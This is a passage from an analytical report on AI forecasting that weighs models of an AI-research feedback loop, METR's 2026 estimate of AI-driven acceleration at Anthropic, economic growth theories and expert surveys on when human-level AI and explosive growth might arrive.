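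Eth and Davidson estimated the returns by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 24 months, the returns would have been 24/15, or 1.6. Across several fields, Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so the returns were probably above one.

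That comparison attributes all the progress to the researchers, but the computing power they used to test ideas also grew rapidly over the same years. In the scenario that Eth and Davidson consider, that growth stops.

### Experiments, training runs and the time round the loop

In a July note, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which the speed of AI research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, ten times as much labour would make research about 3.5 times as fast. If returns of 1.2 had been measured while chips grew in step with labour, fixing the number of chips would cut them to 0.66, below the 1 needed to sustain the explosion. Returns would have to start above 1.8 to stay above 1.

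Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If the amount needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as software improves, computing power stops being a bottleneck. It may not fall that fast, because some improvements show their full value only in large training runs, as the transformer did, and a company that tested ideas only in small runs would overlook them.

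Training a new system also takes months, and its developers cannot use it for research until training ends. Eth and Davidson suggest that efficiency gains could shorten training. A company that makes training ten times as efficient can train an equally good system in a tenth of the time, or a better one in the same time, but it cannot use the whole gain for both.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go round this loop once, and argues that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply the AI's ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. After a year it is 32,768 times as capable, and the next generation will improve it even more. But only a finite number of generations have passed by any date, so the curve never becomes vertical. Now suppose each generation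 adds only a fixed amount of ability but takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then one and a half. Infinitely many generations fit into one year, so ability goes to infinity by the end of it.

The generation time cannot shrink forever, because training and testing take some time on any hardware. Ord expects growth to stop being faster than exponential when the generation time stops falling, and thinks a vertical asymptote is somewhat less likely than recent economic models imply. This barely weakens the case for a singularity in the growth sense, because a 32,768-fold improvement in a year would break most charts. But it does weaken any forecast whose date depends on when a hyperbola becomes vertical.

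### The models that turn feedback into dates

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to simulate the whole feedback loop. As AI automates more tasks, investment rises and research on chips and software speeds up, which increases effective compute and lets AI automate still more. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years.

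The AI Futures Project's model focuses on AI companies. Effective compute determines how well AI writes code and how good its research taste is, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Both affect the speed of software progress, which in turn increases effective compute. The simulation first reaches the Automated Coder milestone and then the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It then reaches AGI in the group's strict sense.

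The least certain step is deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. At first, the group inferred this from time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the same update.

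In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the uplift is *U* today and an Automated Coder would provide *U*\*, and if the part above one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*T* = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a twofold uplift in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above one, and a 20-fold uplift for an Automated Coder. Going from twofold to 20-fold takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting from a 1.2-fold uplift moves the date to about May 2029, and a doubling time of 3.5 months moves it to about November 2027. The estimate of present uplift is shaky, but a fivefold error in the part above one shifts the date by only about a year.

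The authors combined this method with time horizons, company revenue and their own judgement.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

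The three used the same model, but their median dates still differed by 26 months and the late ends of their ranges by four decades. The August version also simulated the training runs needed to put software improvements to use. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, as one would expect from Ord's argument.

### The 2025 critique

The group had replaced its earlier timeline models after the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique in 2025. The blogger Mowshowitz praised titotal in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* for sharing the critique's code and letting the original authors comment before publication.

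One of titotal's main criticisms was of a version of the time-horizon forecast in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, any number of doublings fits within 50 months, so the forecast date hardly depends on what AI can do today. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 34 months, and an AI with a one-second horizon would get there in 46. With a constant doubling time of five months, starting from one second instead of one hour would delay the date by almost five years. The forecast depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal found the case for that shape weak.

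One argument for some acceleration is that an AGI might have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. But this does not justify a 10% reduction or show that the acceleration has begun, and METR's early data favoured the plain exponential.

One author accepted several criticisms and promised to change the write-up, but still disagreed with titotal about method. In August 2026 the group itself listed similar weaknesses. It said nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about acceleration could lead to "vastly different predictions". Coding uplift is less exposed to this problem because its target is a finite number.

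In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as forecasting near-full automation of AI research. The simplified model's median for automating 99% of AI research tasks was 2032. At the time, Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder milestone was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The simplified model uses the same basic loop as the original, so its closeness to Lifland's estimate mildly supports the dates but does not independently test the loop.

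### What exactly has sped up

Forecasts based on these models depend on how much AI helps now. Published figures range from almost nothing to 12-fold, in large part because they measure different things.

The largest firm figure is for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to estimate the gain in research output from this figure. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would multiply a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Allowing for wordier code could lower this to about 2, and Kwa settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

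By Greenblatt's formula, if each researcher becomes 2.8 times as productive, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because experiments still need chips. To double the speed of research, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

Surveys of staff give higher figures. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the spring. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took this to mean that AI was as useful as letting every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. METR (2026) argued in May that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find such gains hard to judge. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers believed AI had made them about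 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

A repeat of the trial found that newer tools made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low because some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help a lot. Many also now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output. Neither the trial nor the surveys can show precisely how much faster people work.

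### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To measure progress itself, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on unreleased models. In its November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. In a chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A milestone eight years away at the old pace would be 4.2 years away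 at 1.9 times that pace, and between 2.8 and 7.3 years away across the wider range.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two explanations from the report. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep and the speed-up too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure is misleading.

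Faster progress is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

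Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. In August it said in a public document that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

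The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also points out that public models alone could still fit a steady trend with one jump, so the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to double the pace of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which AI has not sped up, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speedup is perhaps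 tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5-fold only a few months earlier, unless AI's usefulness rose extremely quickly or something besides AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks. Cotra's reasoning also shows that a speed-up can fade, because ideas keep getting harder to find and AI has to help more and more just to hold progress at twice the old pace. If AI's help grows faster than is needed to hold that pace, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

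### The November revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. They estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, roughly what crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed implies. Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

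Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
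| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method extends the faster recent trend and assumes no further acceleration from automation, so a reader who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion could still accept the date it gives.

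Most of the methods rely on data from one company, so the closeness of their dates is only weak support for them. The February date is the most fragile, because it is based on the small group of unusually fast runs left after discarding all those that METR's estimate contradicts. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were only 1.3-fold, in which case the filter kept the wrong runs. Requiring the runs also to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later. The authors looked for reasons why their model had not predicted the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that their hurried post might contain modelling errors.

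Lifland and Kokotajlo had earlier found, in February, that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They later raised this figure to 75%. By November, they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but thought it was too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

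## From superintelligence to record-breaking growth

Even if the November forecasters are right and AI can do all of an AI company's research by the end of 2027, record-breaking growth would not follow immediately. Economists disagree about how long it would take and whether AI would push growth outside the industrial range at all. The argument for such growth starts with the history of population.

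### The loop that falling birth rates broke

For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. A better plough fed more children, and some of them grew up to invent other things. This loop can speed up because everybody can use the idea of a plough at once, even though only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) illustrates the acceleration with an economy that has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation, people have four times as much to reinvest, so each stock grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Output reaches 36, a ninefold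 increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

Roodman fitted an equation with this property, plus random shocks, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He then simulated thousands of possible futures, and output went to infinity in practically all of them. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The technical paper, Roodman (2026), gives the same median. Growth becomes very fast shortly before output reaches infinity. A colleague of Roodman's calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043.

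The early data are rough. The figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. A more serious problem is that world output since 1990 has grown more slowly and steadily than the model implies, so the most recent evidence counts against the 2047 date. Roodman does not expect infinite output, and reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable. When he included natural resources that growth uses up, projected output collapsed instead of exploding.

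The loop broke because richer people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, although output has kept rising. In the models that economists find most plausible, ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers has to keep growing just to hold growth steady. Growth accelerates if that number rises with output, and otherwise stays level or fades. The same theory therefore explains why growth accelerated until about 1880 and has not accelerated since.

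AI workers could restore the link between higher output and a larger workforce, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI within months.

### History as a series of jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fits the same record with three periods of steady growth separated by jumps, instead of Roodman's smooth curve. World output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the underlying doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. Each jump made growth more than a hundred times faster. Another jump of the same size would make the economy double every one to three weeks.

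The date is much less certain than the speed. If the industrial period lasts for as many doublings as earlier periods did, the next change would come in 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier period is used for comparison. Another way of counting gives 1976 or 1996, which had both passed by the time Hanson finished the paper.

Two changes are very few to extrapolate from, and the 6.3-year figure has not held up well. Hanson's fit put the economy in the middle of a slow transition from a doubling time of about 15 years to one of 6.3 years. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double after 2000. But the record does weaken the argument against a singularity that growth has been steady for so long that it must stay steady, because the same reasoning, applied to six thousand years of farming, would have ruled out the industrial economy.

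### What AI workers could do to growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe three routes by which AI could cause explosive growth, all of which start from AI that can substitute for human workers.

One route is the old loop between output and ideas. Suppose that 1% more of every input that people can produce raises output by *β*%, and that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by *r*%. Growth accelerates if

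*β* + *r* > 1

Studies of the United States put *r* at about 0.32. Today people can use output to make machines and buildings but not workers. Machines and buildings account for about 0.3 of production, so *r* + *β* is about 0.62, below the threshold of 1 above which growth accelerates. If firms could also manufacture workers, *β* would be close to 1, because doubling both the factories and the workforce should double output. The sum would then be about 1.3. Growth would still accelerate if *β* were well below 1, as long as it stayed above 0.68.

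Another route requires only enough workers, not new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware matching the brain's computation would cost about $15,000 per worker, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output in AI workers and machines would grow by more than 30% a year. Many countries already save that much. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the hardware would cost ten times as much, and no savings rate would be high enough to produce that growth. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so underestimating the brain's computation tenfold would delay the result by roughly eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

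The last route is a single large jump in output. If AI took over 90% of tasks and the remaining 10% were only a moderate bottleneck, output could rise a hundredfold. That would mean growth of about 30% a year if the rise took 17 years, but less than 10% a year if it took 50. The slower rate is well short of explosive growth, although no large economy has sustained it for 50 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu then assessed the objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow automation, and judged each one unlikely to block explosive growth. They still put the odds of it happening by 2100 at only about even, because the small chances of each obstacle add up and nobody has tested these models on an economy growing that fast. Their estimate covers 77 years, so it is very little help in judging the next ten.

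### The century in a decade

Forethought calculated how much research it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. It starts from Jones's 1995 equation, here rewritten for the growth rate of technology as a whole:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is total research effort and *α* is a constant. As before, the exponents account for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.

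Over the past century, research effort grew by about 4% a year. In this equation, that produces technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To reach ten times that pace immediately, research effort must rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because problems get harder faster. Ten years of 40% growth multiply it by another 29, so the total increase is about 620-fold.

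That is impossible for people, but it may be possible for AI. Forethought's forecast begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. In 2025 it estimated that AI's potential research effort was growing 25-fold a year, because each year software became about ten times as efficient and the chips available to run it multiplied 2.5-fold. In its cautious scenario, training runs stop growing, no software feedback loop appears, and research effort grows only fivefold a year. Even so, effort increases ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for about three centuries of progress.

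The cautious scenario makes one optimistic assumption, that the stock of chips running AI doubles every year for ten years. This is doubtful because growth in computing power is becoming harder to pay for. But the result holds even at much lower growth rates. If chips multiplied by 1.3 a year and efficiency by 1.5, research effort would still grow about 800-fold in ten years.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up about 70% of the input to research and that the other inputs stay fixed. By its equations, AI's contribution then has to grow about 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. In its cautious scenario, the growth is still more than a thousand times larger than that.

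Forethought's case weakens far more if some experiments have to happen one after another, as when a drug trial must finish before anybody can design the next one. Once AI has done all the work that can be done in parallel, more AI researchers would add very little. In a footnote, Forethought models this by letting the pace of progress rise with the logarithm of research effort. If effort grows fivefold a year, it increases about ten-million-fold over a decade, and progress ends up about 13 times as fast as today. The average over the decade is about seven times today's pace, or seventy years of progress in ten. That is before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and Forethought concedes that under this model its case "no longer seems clear".

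Forethought replies that AI could also get more out of each experiment. With almost unlimited thinking, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the most informative trials, reanalysing old data and running simulations. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could advance much faster and raise the average pace. I find the first argument plausible, but it is untested because no field has yet been able to apply so much analysis to a single trial.

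A field that improves very quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, which complicates the part about raising the average. Forethought mentions this only in another footnote.

### The slowest tasks hold back the rest

As farms became vastly more productive, food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. Farming now makes up a small part of rich economies, so further improvements in farming barely affect total growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their models, these hard-to-improve parts of the economy can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of research.

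Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea, which they call "weak links". Suppose AI does a share *s* of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

The number *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it can't at all, and at one or above no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%, because software is about 2% of the American economy. Perfectly automating half of all labour, roughly the part that people do at a computer, would raise output by about 19%.

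Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same model but get enormous gains, because they consider values of *σ* between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible and let the workers and machines that AI replaces move to the tasks it cannot do. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves those workers and machines idle. The table applies both formulas to the same cases.

| Share of work automated | *σ* = 0.3, nobody moves | *σ* = 0.3, everybody moves | *σ* = 0.5, nobody moves | *σ* = 0.5, everybody moves |
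|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Workers need time to retrain for a different occupation, such as from accountant to electrician, so the smaller figures are a better guide to the first few years and the larger ones to later decades. Both formulas also assume that AI does its share of the work infinitely well, which overstates the gain. Even so, the table shows why two careful groups can agree about AI and still produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

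Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. To do this, they use ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks American firms have automated since 1950, a step they call "heroic". They find that if automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the later productivity growth would not have happened.

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% in 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not yet on that path.

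Neither simulation produces explosive growth within ten years. But both base their pace of automation on past machines, which differ from a superintelligence that could design and direct its own robots. The results are therefore better evidence about the years before superintelligence than the years after it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how much such bottlenecks limit growth.

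### What economists forecast

Most forecasts by economists concern AI that helps workers or replaces some of them, and these forecasts are low. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and arrived at 0.7 points, which would still only raise growth from 2% to 2.7%.

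Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but argues that growth will not speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites as historical evidence that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Growth did not change even though a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

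This is good evidence that a major technology can leave the growth rate unchanged. It is weaker evidence about AI that can replace nearly every worker, because none of those inventions could do that. Electrification, for example, still required electricians, and their number did not rise with the output of power stations.

### Robots that build robots

Superintelligence would remove weak links in the physical economy only by way of machines, and somebody has to build those. A 2026 forum post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, uses this to estimate the longest likely delay. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and "takeoff" here means the arrival of a superintelligence that can rapidly improve its own software.)

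The post assumes that AI can automate the building of its own successors some time between 2028 and 2032. Such an AI would think much faster than people but learn slowly, because acquiring a difficult new skill would require training a new model, which takes weeks or months. It could not simply use more chips, since growth in computing power would be slowing by then. The way out is through industry:

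- AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work by 2030 to 2034.
- Manufacturers spend three to five years converting factories, as chipmakers did after ChatGPT, and by 2034 to 2039 the robot industry can build computers on the scale that human industry can.
- The robots then build more robots and factories. If their industry doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and so does the supply of chips.

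By 2044 to 2050, AI could therefore train new models about a thousand times as fast, and would find any missing breakthrough within months. The author offers this as an upper bound and, in the comments, gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. The timeline depends most on the robot industry doubling every year. If it doubled every two years, the last stage would take twenty years instead of ten.

Growth would break the charts before this takeoff. The post compares the robot industry at the end of the conversion to today's car industry, which has revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year. After about four more annual doublings, the yearly increase in the robot industry's production would equal roughly 30% of today's world output. This would happen between about 2038 and 2043, so even this slow path comes close to the ten-year limit.

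Land and energy would not stop growth by then. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and that cities and buildings cover only 1.5% of habitable land. A hundredfold expansion would take 17 years at 30% a year, even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. Commenters on the forum post thought its schedule was too slow, because investors who expect a robot boom will start building before robots are profitable, as they did with data centres.

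### Rules, habits and customers

Governments could slow this growth. Large data centres are easy to find and regulate, and laws could require human supervision in courts and hospitals, which would keep some tasks slow however capable AI became. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably delay explosive growth but not prevent it, because a country that held back would lose both wealth and military power. They cite Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took both abroad anyway from the 1780s onwards, and Britain gave up in the 1840s. This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading to other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict one at home.

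In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly even if no new laws restrict it. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to be similarly slow, particularly in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

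They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about what AI will become, and their timetable partly depends on that doubt. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) that an AI able to do most office jobs could plan its own introduction, whereas factory owners in 1900 had to work out the new layout themselves. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable to widely used, partly because companies had to hire technicians, security experts and trainers, but such an AI could do those jobs too. Alexander considers regulation the best argument for a long delay, but notes that it has held up even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

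Alexander also points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer companies at the same stage. This is evidence of quick adoption, but extending the trend soon leads to absurd results. If AI companies took in $100 billion a year and tripled it annually, their revenue would equal today's entire world output, about $125 trillion, in about six and a half years.

Well before that, after three and a half years, revenue would be nearly 4% of today's world output, and it would have to grow by another 7% of world output in the following year. Either total output would be growing at a record pace, or customers would be paying for AI with money they used to spend on something else. A firm that replaces a $60,000 employee with a $50,000 AI subscription adds $50,000 to AI revenue but may produce the same amount as before. So fast growth in AI revenue alone can't show that an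 economic explosion has begun.

Revenue growth may also slow. If revenue triples next year and then multiplies by 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 in the following years, it reaches $2.8 trillion after five years. That would make it one of the largest industries in the world, with revenue equal to about 2% of world output.

### Putting the two steps together

Alexander's essay is unusual because it gives separate odds for the arrival of AGI and for the delay between AGI and a later stage. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The later stage is an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories.

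| Alexander's estimate | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Delay from AGI to a century of technology in a year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| Delay from AGI until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | – |

Drawing straight lines between these points gives a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. To find the chance that the later stage also arrives by then, we multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the chance that the later stage follows in the time remaining, then add the results. For now, we assume that the length of the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

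| AGI arrives | Chance | Average chance that the delay ends by 2036 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 49% | 12.3% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 36% | 9.0% |
| 2035–2036 | 4.5% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Total | 54.5% | | about 22% |

But the two steps are probably related. If AI is very good at AI research, AGI will come early and the next stage will follow quickly. If chips run short or current methods reach a limit, both will be slow. In the extreme case, where earlier AGI always means a shorter delay, the chance rises from 22% to about 37%.

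Earlier AGI could also mean a longer delay. In 2027 there would be few robots and relatively few chips, so growth might be held up until more were built, while AGI in 2040 could use a large robot industry immediately. If the earliest AGI always went with the longest delay, Alexander's figures would give no chance by 2036. Shared causes such as AI's skill at research seem more important than these shortages, so a figure somewhat above 22% is reasonable.

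The chance of record-breaking growth could be higher or lower than that figure. Explosive growth requires far less than a century of technological progress in a year, so it could happen without an AI that meets Alexander's definition. But his definition concerns what an AI could do with laboratories and factories, and its owners might not have given it any. His estimates for AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs give almost the same result, about 21% by the end of 2036 if the steps are independent.

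AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave odds for the delay that were broadly similar to Alexander's. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Alexander's figures imply 25% and about 63% for the same periods, but for a more extreme speed-up.

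In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and output "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s, just after the ten-year limit. Moving the limit to the end of 2039 raises the independent estimate only from 22% to 27%, because so much of the remaining probability is on very long delays. An earlier AGI would not rule out those delays, so even if AGI were certain to arrive by the end of 2027, the chance of reaching the later stage by the end of 2036 would be only about one half.

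## What surveys of experts and forecasters say

Alexander's odds are one person's judgement, while surveys collect judgements from hundreds or thousands of people. The surveys' central dates for human-level AI range from 2030 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

### AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, which emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* the third.

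The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. A second question is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | People who answered | Every task: 10% chance by | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 10% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
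|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 (21% of those invited) | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Only some respondents saw each question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Each person gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. So 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the year a typical respondent would give for a 50% chance.

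Researchers' forecasts vary widely around the averages. In 2016, researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who did theirs in North America put it 74 years away. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Researchers with long careers or many citations did not give significantly different dates from their colleagues.

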